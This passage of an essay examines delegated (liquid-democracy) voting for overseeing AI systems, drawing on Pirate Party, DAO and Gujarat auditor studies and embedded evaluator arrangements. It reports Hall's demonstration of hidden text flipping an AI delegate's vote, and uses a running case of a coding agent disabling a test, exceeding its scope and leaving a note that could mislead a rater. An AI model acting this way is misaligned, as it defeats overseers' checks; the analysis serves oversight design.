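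This objection is about who made the decision, so higher fidelity cannot answer it. A company could partly answer it by asking Dana to authorise her representative for a named kind of question, and by sending her a draft ballot that counts only if she confirms it. If she didn't respond, she would be counted as abstaining. She would still save most of the time it takes to vote herself. The company could also report how many of the votes came from people who had confirmed them. It could ask colleagues whether they would then accept the result, but none of these projects has tested this.

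Habermolt's builders warn that a representative nobody corrects comes to reflect the company that built its model. If that company also built the coding agent whose behavior is being voted on, its preferences could help decide the rules for its own product, in a vote that appears to come from fifteen colleagues.

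## How do proxies gather power, and how are they captured?

Like the maker of an AI representative, a human proxy can gain influence over other people's votes without asking for it. The best evidence of how proxies use this influence comes from a German political party and from online organisations whose members vote with digital tokens.

### Super-voters in the Pirate Party

In *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy*, Kling, Kunegis and colleagues (2015) analysed daily copies of the German Pirate Party's LiquidFeedback database from August 2010 to November 2013. The party's 13,836 registered users cast 499,009 votes on 6,517 proposals and made 14,964 delegations.

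Most voters received no delegations and a few received a great many. Voting weights roughly followed a power law with an exponent of 1.38, so voters with ten times the weight were about 24 times as rare. Only 38 people ever held more than 100 delegations. Inequality grew over the period, and mutual delegations became rarer as small circles of people who trusted one another were replaced by a few hubs with many followers.

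Principals chose proxies who had often voted differently from them. Before the delegation, principal and proxy had voted the same way 61% of the time, compared with 51% for two members picked at random.

Kling and colleagues studied how "super-voters" used their voting power by counting how often a voter could have decided a vote alone, and how often that voter actually reversed the result the others would have reached. The second number was on average about a third of the first, and the ratio was lower for the most powerful voters. The researchers conclude that super-voters "use their power wisely", which is a stronger claim than the data support. A proxy who tossed a coin would have reversed half of the votes she could decide, so a ratio of one third shows only modest restraint. Siding with the majority also doesn't show wisdom if the majority is wrong.

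If the principals had abstained instead of delegating their votes, 84.9% of the results would have been the same. This figure doesn't measure how they would have voted themselves.

Kling and colleagues think super-voters showed restraint because everyone could see their votes and principals could withdraw delegations immediately, but they see no reason to assume the restraint will last. In *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (2018), Gölz and colleagues point out that a balanced distribution of power is just as desirable when super-voters act responsibly. The party's members seem to have agreed, since many stopped using the platform during a debate about whether super-voters were democratic.

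### One token, one vote

Hall and Miyazaki (2024), in *What Happens When Anyone Can Be Your Representative?*, studied decisions with more money at stake, using data on over 250,000 voters and 1,700 proposals in 18 decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, which make decisions through software on the Ethereum blockchain. On average, holders delegated 17% of the voting tokens, and these were concentrated among the most popular proxies. Proxies who voted more often received more tokens, which Hall and Miyazaki take as a sign that principals choose with some information. That may be so, but a proxy who votes often isn't necessarily right, and people may also vote more often once others rely on them.

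*What happens when anyone can be your representative?*, a summary Hall wrote for a16z crypto, an investment firm he advises, adds that the average proxy voted on only 33% of proposals. It also says that even the most powerful proxies usually held a small fraction of all tokens and had a lot of influence mainly because so few others voted. If holders vote with only 10% of all tokens, a proxy who holds 2% casts a fifth of the votes.

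These organisations give a vote to each token instead of each person, and Strnad notes that in most of them the voting rights are publicly traded. He cites a study which found that fewer than ten token holders or proxies controlled a majority of the votes in 17 of 21 DAOs. Some of that concentration reflects wealth and would exist without delegation. Pirate Party members all started with one vote, so their experience is a better guide to what might happen on a panel of colleagues.

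### An honest proxy with too much weight

A proxy can become too powerful without anyone behaving badly. Suppose the twelve laypeople choose their engineers one after another, and a web page shows how many votes each engineer already has. If each layperson picks an engineer with a probability proportional to those votes, early choices attract later ones, and one engineer ends up with a majority in 69% of cases. If the page hides the numbers and everyone picks at random, this happens in about 20% of cases.

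If engineers are right 70% of the time and laypeople 55%, a direct vote is right 73.9% of the time. Delegation raises this to 76.7% when everyone picks a proxy at random, but lowers it to 72.6% when the running totals are visible, even though all three engineers are honest and equally good.

Li and Pournaras (2026), in *Resilient Liquid Democracy*, simulated the same process using data from Aarau's budget vote. As they increased how strongly popularity attracts delegations from zero to the highest level they consider plausible, the largest proxy's share rose from 14% to 64%. In a more abstract model of 150 voters, where proxies could pass votes on, nearly all votes ended up with one person. Randomised experiments in other settings have found that visible popularity attracts further endorsements, but nobody has measured the size of this effect for delegations, and the simulations assume it.

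A proxy who holds many votes can also do damage by being absent. If Ruth holds nine votes and is on holiday, none of them are cast, and her principals may not find out until after the count. Low attendance by proxies in DAOs suggests this is a common problem.

### A proxy someone buys or threatens

Delegation reduces how many people an outsider has to win over. In a direct vote, the coding agent's supplier would need to win over eight of the fifteen colleagues to be certain of the verdict. If the twelve laypeople have divided their votes evenly among the engineers, the supplier would need only two engineers, and if one engineer holds eight votes, it would need only that engineer.

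One bought vote matters more after delegation. Suppose the agent did exceed its scope and one of the three engineers has agreed to deny it. The chance that a direct vote finds the violation falls from 74% to 61%. It falls further, from 78% to 49%, when the vote is delegated to the engineers, because both honest engineers must then be right.

A bribe can also be cheap compared with the value of the votes it buys. The buyer must offer enough to outweigh the proxy's own interest in the verdict and the risk of exposure, but needn't compensate the principals, who may never learn of the bribe. Li and Pournaras cite a press report about a user who spent $10,000 to control votes worth $6.5 million in the Arbitrum DAO, where lobbying markets openly sell delegated voting power for individual proposals.

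Threats work the same way. Some members of the 2016 US Electoral College received death threats meant to change or block their votes, and two resigned instead of voting. In a company, the pressure might be only a manager's remark that the supplier's contract is up for renewal next month.

Principals are badly placed to notice when a proxy has been captured. In the Pirate Party, many principals had chosen proxies who often disagreed with them, so one more disagreement would hardly have stood out. A layperson who delegated because she can't read an AI's logs has even less chance of telling a bought verdict from an honest mistake.

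### A proxy paid by the party it judges

A judge whose income depends on the party being judged can be captured without a bribe. An auditor who hopes for another contract next year has a reason to be lenient, even if the client never mentions it. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured how much this matters and what happens when the arrangement changes.

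In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential had to submit a yearly audit by a firm they chose and paid. Auditors needed new certification every two years, couldn't audit the same plant more than three years in a row and could lose their licence for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

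The researchers randomly put about half of 473 plants under a new system. It assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, unannounced. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. It ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

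Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but repeat measurements showed that 59% exceeded it. Most of the reported values were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors reported a share of compliant readings 29 percentage points higher than the repeat measurements showed. The new system cut this gap by about 80%, to roughly five points.

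Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution for the plants in the new one, so better auditors didn't cause the change. The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions. Those plants risked the harshest penalties, such as having their electricity disconnected, which the regulator reserved for large violations.

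The trial can't separate the effects of the reform's parts because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when payment for accuracy began, which suggests that this payment had an effect of its own, but the researchers did not randomise the timing. They expect the parts to depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the checks. If nobody repeated the readings, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a side payment. Some false reporting continued after the reform.

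AI developers who choose and pay their own evaluators create the same conflict of interest. The trial is good evidence that such a conflict can corrupt reports even under strict formal rules, and that the same people report more truthfully under other incentives. The 80% figure is much less likely to apply to AI, and Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms available in the first year, a regulator that could impose the new system and a quantity that a second laboratory could remeasure within days. Assigning evaluators at random does little if only two or three organisations can evaluate a model. An evaluator may also depend on the developer for access to the model, so the developer could punish a harsh report even if somebody else pays the fee.

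An agent's log is in one way easier to recheck than pollution, because it doesn't change between readings. But honest readers still disagree. Two engineers who are each right 70% of the time, with independent errors, reach different verdicts on 42% of logs, so evidence of capture comes from the direction of many disagreements rather than from a single one. If an evaluator and a second reader are equally skilled and unbiased, each should be the more lenient one in about half of their disagreements. If they disagree on 42 of 100 logs and the evaluator is more lenient in 30 of those, chance alone would produce a split that uneven less than once in a hundred times.

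### How Hall misled his own AI delegate

An AI rater doesn't need a fee or fear for its job, but the party it judges may be able to influence it through what it reads. Andrew Hall, co-author of the DAO study, tested this in *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*. He used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to build a delegate based on his views on how companies should be run, then gave it a shareholder proposal asking Microsoft to report on human rights risks in its AI systems. The delegate recommended voting no, for reasons he recognised as his own. When he added text to the proposal that human readers couldn't see, including invented claims about who supported it, the delegate recommended voting yes.

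Hall also built an adviser that imitated ISS, one of the two firms that dominate the market for shareholder voting recommendations. With the right instructions, it agreed with ISS on more than 90% of 35 real proposals, but small changes to the instructions' wording noticeably shifted the rate. It was harder to mislead than a model without such instructions, but it still reversed its recommendation on one proposal after Hall added a visible section presenting the issue as a priority for investors.

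These are demonstrations by one person and give no success rate. Hall says that advanced models often detect hidden text, and models newer than the ones he used may do so more reliably. But an agent has an unusually good opportunity to plant such text, because it writes much of its own log. The note calling the disabled test obsolete could also mislead an AI rater, whether or not anyone meant it to.

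### When one supplier changes its model

Misleading a rater through a log affects one case. A change to the underlying model can affect every vote that depends on it.

Suppose 101 people each have their own AI rater, with its own instructions, but all the raters run on one supplier's model. The supplier releases an update that makes the model slightly more lenient, which lowers each rater's chance of reporting a violation in a certain kind of borderline log from 55% to 45%. If the raters vote independently, the calculation behind Condorcet's theorem shows that the chance of a majority reporting a violation falls from 84% to 16%. If their votes are correlated, the drop will be smaller, but the update still moves all the raters in the same direction.

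Unlike a briber, who would have to approach people one by one, the model's supplier doesn't have to contact anyone. It may not even intend the effect, which could come from trying to make the model more polite. A cap on weights doesn't help either, since each rater still casts only one vote.

Hall expects something similar in shareholder voting. JPMorgan is reportedly replacing human proxy advisers with an AI system for votes on $7 trillion in assets. Two advisers, ISS and Glass Lewis, control more than 90% of the market, and Hall imagines three AI systems replacing them, with 80% of the votes. Companies and activists would then write proposals to suit three models instead of persuading shareholders. The people who write the systems' instructions would also have power, since Hall's experiment showed that a change of emphasis can change the votes.

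A company can at least detect such changes. It could keep a fixed set of old logs, run each new version of the rater on them before using it for real votes, and check whether the verdicts have shifted in one direction. This takes little work, but someone has to keep the test logs from the supplier, who could otherwise adjust the model to pass.

### Should anyone see who delegated to whom?

If proxies vote in public, the people who delegated to them can check how they voted, which may explain the restraint of the Pirate Party's super-voters. But anyone who bribed or threatened a proxy can check too. Public delegations expose voters to similar pressure, because a manager can see which of his staff delegated to the engineer who keeps criticizing his project. They also show which proxies hold the most votes, so outsiders know whom to bribe or threaten, and voters can delegate to whoever is already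 popular.

Permanent secrecy would make retaliation harder, but principals could not tell whether their proxy had voted as promised. If nobody could inspect the delegations even afterwards, members would also have to trust whoever counted the votes.

Li and Pournaras propose a compromise in which delegations stay secret until voting ends and then become public. Each voter encrypts a ranked list of proxies and a fallback ballot, which counts only if none of those proxies votes. The encrypted file goes onto a public ledger. A committee holds the keys in pieces, so no single member can open a file early. After the deadline, the members publish their pieces, and anyone can decrypt the files and repeat the count. A voter under pressure can submit what a bully demands and later replace it, and the bully can't tell whether the contents have changed.

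The protection has gaps. A bully can order the voter to submit exactly once, and enough committee members acting together can open the files early. The most serious gap is that secrecy ends at the count, so a buyer can withhold payment until he sees whether the voter voted as agreed, and a manager can retaliate the following week. Secrecy during the vote also stops proxies from learning whom they represent, so they can't consult those people. Nobody can notice that Ruth is about to receive a majority, and Dana can't see whether the product manager she chose will pass her vote to an engineer.

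In the proposal's simulations, which were based on twenty budget votes, the most popular 30% of proxies failed to vote. When each principal had one proxy, 26% of all ballots went uncounted. With ranked proxies and fallback ballots, 3% went uncounted, all of them the failed proxies' own. But this assumes that every principal prepares a fallback ballot, and in the case of the log, a layperson's fallback would be a vote on something she hasn't read. She might do better to name a second engineer and abstain if both engineers fail to vote.

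Fallback ballots also don't make a proxy any more likely to represent her principals. When the less expert half of the Aarau voters delegated to people who voted on their own preferences, the outcome matched a full direct vote slightly less well than if that half had abstained. No organisation has yet used the system in a real vote.

### Recall, random assignment and independent payment

Easy recall lets principals quickly remove a proxy they distrust, provided they are paying attention. It also gives proxies a reason to seek popularity. In the Pirate Party, people became more likely to approve proposals and to side with the majority as they gained delegations, which Kling and colleagues suspect was due to social pressure. That may be harmless or even welcome in a party, but an engineer who votes with the majority to keep her principals adds no independent judgement about what a log shows.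 Recall is worse if the people who can withdraw their votes are the ones the proxy is scrutinising. The Gujarat reform worked partly by taking away the factories' power to dismiss their auditors.

Random assignment prevents anyone from seeking out a lenient judge. If the draw also gives each engineer the same number of principals, no engineer can collect a majority through popularity. But principals can no longer use what they know about the engineers, even if several of them have seen that Marek reads logs more carefully than the others. The draw also needs a list of qualified people, and whoever controls that list becomes worth capturing. Random assignment suits questions of fact better than questions of value, on which Dana would want a proxy who shares her view of what agents should do.

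Paying judges from a common pool removes the direct link between a verdict and a fee, but somebody has to fund and run the pool. If AI developers fund it, they may still have a say in its budget. This arrangement also costs more. In Gujarat, the fee was almost twice what plants normally paid, even before the repeat measurements. A flat fee rewards an auditor for doing as little as possible unless someone checks the work, and a bonus for accuracy needs a reliable standard. The pollution audits used a second reading with the same kind of instrument, but the standard for a log would be another engineer's opinion. An engineer whose bonus depends on matching that opinion will try to guess it.

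## Where could delegated judgement fit in the oversight of AI?

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a trial in which people delegated votes about what an AI system did or should do. The closest studies each lack part of this arrangement. Low and colleagues gave real people representatives on Habermolt, but the representatives were AI systems that wrote opinions and ranked statements. Sakai and colleagues, who believe they were the first to combine a language model's answers through liquid democracy, used groups of that model's answers as the voters. Li and Pournaras had to simulate delegation because Aarau's residents had voted without it. *Training AI to Govern for Us* describes a business-school class in which AI agents voted in a mock legislature.

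Any role for delegation in AI oversight is therefore a proposal. Some tasks suit it much better than others, depending on whether they have correct answers, how often they recur and who can see the evidence.

### Four tasks for a proxy

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) applies social choice theory, the mathematical study of group decisions, to each stage of AI development. The stages run from deciding whether to build a system, through data, labelling and training goals, to the system's behaviour in use. The paper leaves out audits and monitoring after deployment, so it covers labelling, evaluation and rules of behaviour but not rulings on incidents.

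**Labelling outputs for training.** When annotators disagree about a label, developers often take a majority vote, sometimes giving more weight to annotators they consider more reliable. If there is a correct label, this weighting already provides most of the benefit delegation could, because the developer can see every annotator's record. Delegation would help further only if annotators knew things about one another that the records don't show.

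If the label expresses a value, the rule for combining labels may matter more than who holds the votes. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that standard training treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. In an idealised case, this training ranks each answer by how often people prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative.

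Suppose a user asks an agent to disable a test, and the agent can refuse, ask for confirmation or comply. Eight of the fifteen colleagues prefer these in that order. The other seven prefer asking, then complying, then refusing. Refusing is preferred to each alternative by 53% of people. Asking is preferred to refusing by only 47% but to complying by everyone, an average of 73%, so training ranks it first. If the developer instead reduces each pair to the majority's choice before training, refusing wins both of its comparisons and ranks first. Delegating the labelling would still leave the developer to choose between these rules.

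Delegated judgement seems to fit best in **grading evaluation transcripts**. There are too many transcripts for everyone to read, and the cases are similar enough for proxies to build up a meaningful score. Evaluators also stage the situations themselves, so they know at least part of the right answer. An AI rater would be an obvious choice of proxy, but *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) warns that a single capable agent could collect delegations from many users.

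A group must also decide what counts as passing. Bachmann and colleagues suggest setting numerical thresholds by the median of people's proposals, which limits the influence of extreme ones. Suppose five people propose that agents may exceed their scope in at most 1%, 2%, 2%, 4% and 5% of tests. The median is 2% and the average 2.8%. If the last person proposes 50% instead, the average rises to 11.8% but the median stays at 2%. The median does not guard against a concentration of votes, though. If two more people delegate to the person who proposed 50%, it rises to 4%.

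**Ruling on incidents** is harder to delegate to a group. Incidents are rarer and less alike than test transcripts, and much of the evidence may be confidential. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposes to investigate incidents by examining transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. A vote can't replace that work. A panel's ruling also wouldn't be final in a serious case. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, alleging that its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Once investigators have established what happened, a delegated panel could usefully decide whether it broke the rules.

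**Setting rules of behaviour** calls for a different kind of proxy, because a voter needs someone who shares her values. Bachmann and colleagues treat the choice of a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model, as an election with several winners. If nine voters support one set of principles and six support another, a plain count could give the nine all three places on a short list, while a proportional rule would give them two. The group has to choose the principles in advance because it can't vote on every response while the system is running. Bachmann and colleagues also suggest that advocacy groups or regulators with technical expertise could represent the public. That comes close to delegation, but they deliberately propose no specific procedure, which leaves open who would choose these intermediaries.

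### Who chooses the judges now?

Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project gathered about 1,000 people to propose and assess principles for an AI system. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) describes the participants as a roughly representative sample of the US public. Anthropic removed duplicates, adapted the principles slightly and trained a research model on them. It also used one clause in training a model it released.

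Meta's Community Forums also use representative samples. Siu (2025), in *Let the Public Govern AI*, reports that two forums brought together 1,500 people from six countries to discuss chatbots and agents. Participants received briefing materials, talked in small groups and questioned experts. Siu helps run the Stanford laboratory that organises the forums, so she isn't a neutral judge of their value. In 2025 the laboratory announced a similar forum on AI agents with six companies, including Microsoft and PayPal.

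In a 2025 Hoover Institution video, Hall says that AI companies are delegating decisions to citizen assemblies. That is true in a sense, but the delegation comes from the companies rather than from the people an assembly speaks for.

The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to embed have much more expertise. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, six METR staff can see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, apart from a few categories such as customer data and model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's findings, but it can black out passages in narrow categories fixed beforehand. METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts go too far.

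A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. For instance, Apollo can publish information from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

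In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read internal messages. OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for such assessments, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

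| Arrangement | Who chooses the judges | Can the public recall them? | What can outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | The organisers, by sampling | No | No answer key, since the questions concern values |
| Meta's Community Forums | The organisers, by sampling | No | The same |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | No | METR's published findings, apart from redactions |
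| Four assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI | No | Published findings, with limits on evidence from employees |

In every row, the organisers or the developer choose the judges, not the people affected by the verdict. Forum participants resemble the public and evaluators know the subject, but the people affected can't remove either group if they stop trusting it. Published findings let readers check an evaluator's reasoning, but not how often the evaluator is right. Measuring that would require testing the evaluator on staged cases with known answers.

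Another concern is who pays the evaluators. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture directly for its evaluations, and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Their objection fits the evidence from Gujarat, where auditors reported more honestly once the factories no longer chose and paid them. Illinois will require independent audits of AI developers from 2028. A developer can't decline an audit that the law requires, but the requirement doesn't by itself prevent the developer from picking a lenient auditor.

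A public election of evaluators would probably not work well either. Few people have heard of any of these organisations, so votes would tend to go to the best known. Delegation looks more promising among people who can judge one another's skill, such as colleagues or members of a professional association.

### What administrative law offers

Appointed experts can still answer to the people who gave them power. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) looks for lessons in American administrative law, which governs agencies that know more about their fields than the legislature that created them or the courts that review them. He is writing about delegation to AI systems, but most of his lessons apply to human proxies too.

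When Congress delegates power to an agency, it must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and it must be especially explicit about questions of major importance. Dana's delegation could follow the same pattern. "Ruth votes for me on whether an agent changed files outside its task" would be clear enough to check, unlike "Ruth votes for me on AI". A decision to shut down all the company's agents would need a separate authorisation. Caputo thinks people might also want humans to make or closely supervise some choices, such as setting thresholds for critical risks.

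An agency shouldn't settle the limits of its own power either. Caputo notes that the Supreme Court has stopped deferring to agencies' readings of the statutes that authorise them, because it thought deference gave them too much autonomy. So if it is unclear whether Ruth's mandate covers the meaning of "deliberately", the panel, not Ruth, should decide.

Judges who can't assess a technical decision can still review how the agency reached it. They can ask whether the agency considered the whole record and gave its true reasons rather than a justification invented afterwards. Similarly, a layperson reviewing an engineer's verdict may not know whether the agent's commands were necessary, but she can see whether the engineer addressed the note that calls the disabled test obsolete.

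This kind of review catches carelessness better than honest error, because a proxy can consider every line, explain herself sincerely and still be wrong. Caputo hopes that monitoring a model's written reasoning could give people more insight into AI systems than they have into human agencies. But that works only if the written reasoning shows what produced the decision. At OpenAI, Apollo will examine the closely related question of whether reasoning relevant to subversion would be detectable.

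Agencies must also announce proposed rules and consider public comments, partly because the people affected often know things the experts don't. Dana can't interpret the log, but she may know that customers reported failed payments that night. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) objects that liquid democracy addresses who decides but not how they deliberate. A comment period would partly meet that objection if proxies had to respond to the comments.

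Caputo calls his analysis preliminary, and the comparison is clearly imperfect because courts are separate from the agencies they review, while the fifteen colleagues all work for the company whose agent they are judging.

### How much should a verdict bind?

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings carry little weight in decisions. The Democracy Levels framework of Ovadya and colleagues helps describe how much weight they carry, using six levels based on how much power an authority such as a company gives up.

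| Level | General meaning | For the panel of fifteen |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The authority decides alone | Managers judge the log |
| L1 | A democratic process informs the authority | Managers read the panel's verdict and do as they see fit |
| L2 | The result takes effect unless the authority changes or vetoes it by a set procedure | Managers can overrule the panel only on grounds fixed beforehand |
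| L3 | The result is binding | Managers must act on the verdict |
| L4 | A set condition automatically starts a binding process | The panel meets whenever an agent changes a file outside its task |
| L5 | The democratic system also governs when and how such processes run | The panel decides which logs it will judge |

Ovadya and colleagues place both Meta's forums and, with some hesitation, Anthropic's project at L1. They put Meta's Oversight Board at L4 for its rulings on individual posts, although the board wasn't designed to represent the public. A panel can therefore have a lot of power without being democratic in other respects, and the levels don't measure accuracy. The framework therefore also lists questions about a process, such as how well informed the participants are and whether strategic behaviour could distort the result. Ovadya and colleagues warn that giving a poor process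 more power can bind an organisation to a bad decision.

The company could combine features of different levels. Starting reviews automatically seems worthwhile from the beginning, because otherwise managers could send the panel only harmless logs. The company can wait to make the panel's decisions binding until the panel has a track record. It might also let managers veto a consequence, such as shutting down the agent, but not the finding itself. Managers may have good business reasons to keep an agent running, but those reasons have no bearing on whether it disabled the test.

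### One log, from beginning to end

A complete process for the fifteen colleagues would have seven steps, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Sort the question as one of fact or value | Supported by theory only |
| Test possible proxies on cases with known answers | Tested on a visual task, with modest results |
| Let members vote, abstain or delegate | Tested in laboratories, but with delegation and abstention as separate options |
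| Limit each proxy's weight | Supported by theory only |
| Record reasons | Conjecture |
| Recheck a random sample by direct vote | Conjecture, although random checks were part of the reform tested in Gujarat |
| Allow recall | Conjecture, although the Pirate Party used it |

Before anyone opens the log, the panel votes on what "deliberately" requires. This is a question of value, so Dana votes herself or names someone who shares her view. Suppose the panel decides that the agent must have written down the limit on its task and afterwards changed a file outside that limit. Whether the log shows this is a factual question. Deciding which questions are factual needs its own safeguard, because calling a question factual shifts influence to the engineers. Bachmann and colleagues think that decisions about whose preferences count for more should themselves be democratic, for instance through a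 council advised by experts. On a panel this small, any member could ask for a majority vote on whether a question is one of value or fact.

Anyone willing to act as a proxy then takes a calibration test on extracts from staged logs, and the company publishes the scores. Hall reports that programmes in DAOs with convenient interfaces and information on proxies' positions and records raised delegation by roughly 25%. But people in the economists' experiments already delegated too much, so the page that shows Ruth's score should also remind members that they can abstain.

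Suppose Paul, the product manager, and Otto, the designer, read the log and vote. Dana and her finance colleagues Lena and Jonas delegate to Ruth, the company lawyer delegates to Marek, and the remaining six laypeople abstain. Ruth has four votes and Marek two, while the third engineer, Paul and Otto have one each. Ruth holds fewer than half of the nine votes, but she wins whenever any other voter agrees with her. If engineers are right 70% of the time and laypeople 55%, and their errors are independent, the verdict is right 73.2% of the time, slightly less than the 73.9% from a direct vote of all fifteen.

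A cap of three votes per person would have moved Jonas's vote to his second choice, the third engineer, and raised the group's accuracy to 77.3%. If Dana, Lena, Jonas and the lawyer had abstained as well, accuracy would have been 75.2%. Capped delegation does better than abstention here because Paul's and Otto's less reliable votes decide the outcome less often. If those two had also abstained and left the verdict to the three engineers, accuracy would have been 78.4%.

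Each voter records which lines of the log support her verdict before she sees anyone else's verdict. She also answers any comments from colleagues, such as Dana's report of failed payments. Writing the reasons first makes it harder for her to invent a justification after she knows the result.

If the panel judges 400 logs a year, it could pick 40 of them at random and have all fifteen members vote on them again directly. With the voting pattern above, this would add about 270 hours of reading. Even if nobody is biased and the original voters keep to their verdicts, the two methods will disagree on about a quarter of the logs, and the delegated verdict will be right in only 57% of those disagreements. The company would need well over a thousand logs with known answers to confirm so small an advantage, so the repeat votes can't easily show which method is more accurate. They are better at revealing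 a slant, because ten disagreements would split nine to one or more unevenly by chance only about 2% of the time.

After each case, members can read the reasons and withdraw their delegations. They shouldn't be able to withdraw them while a case is open, because they could then drop an engineer once they learned which way she was leaning. The manager who deployed the agent shouldn't have a vote or a say in who stays on as a proxy.
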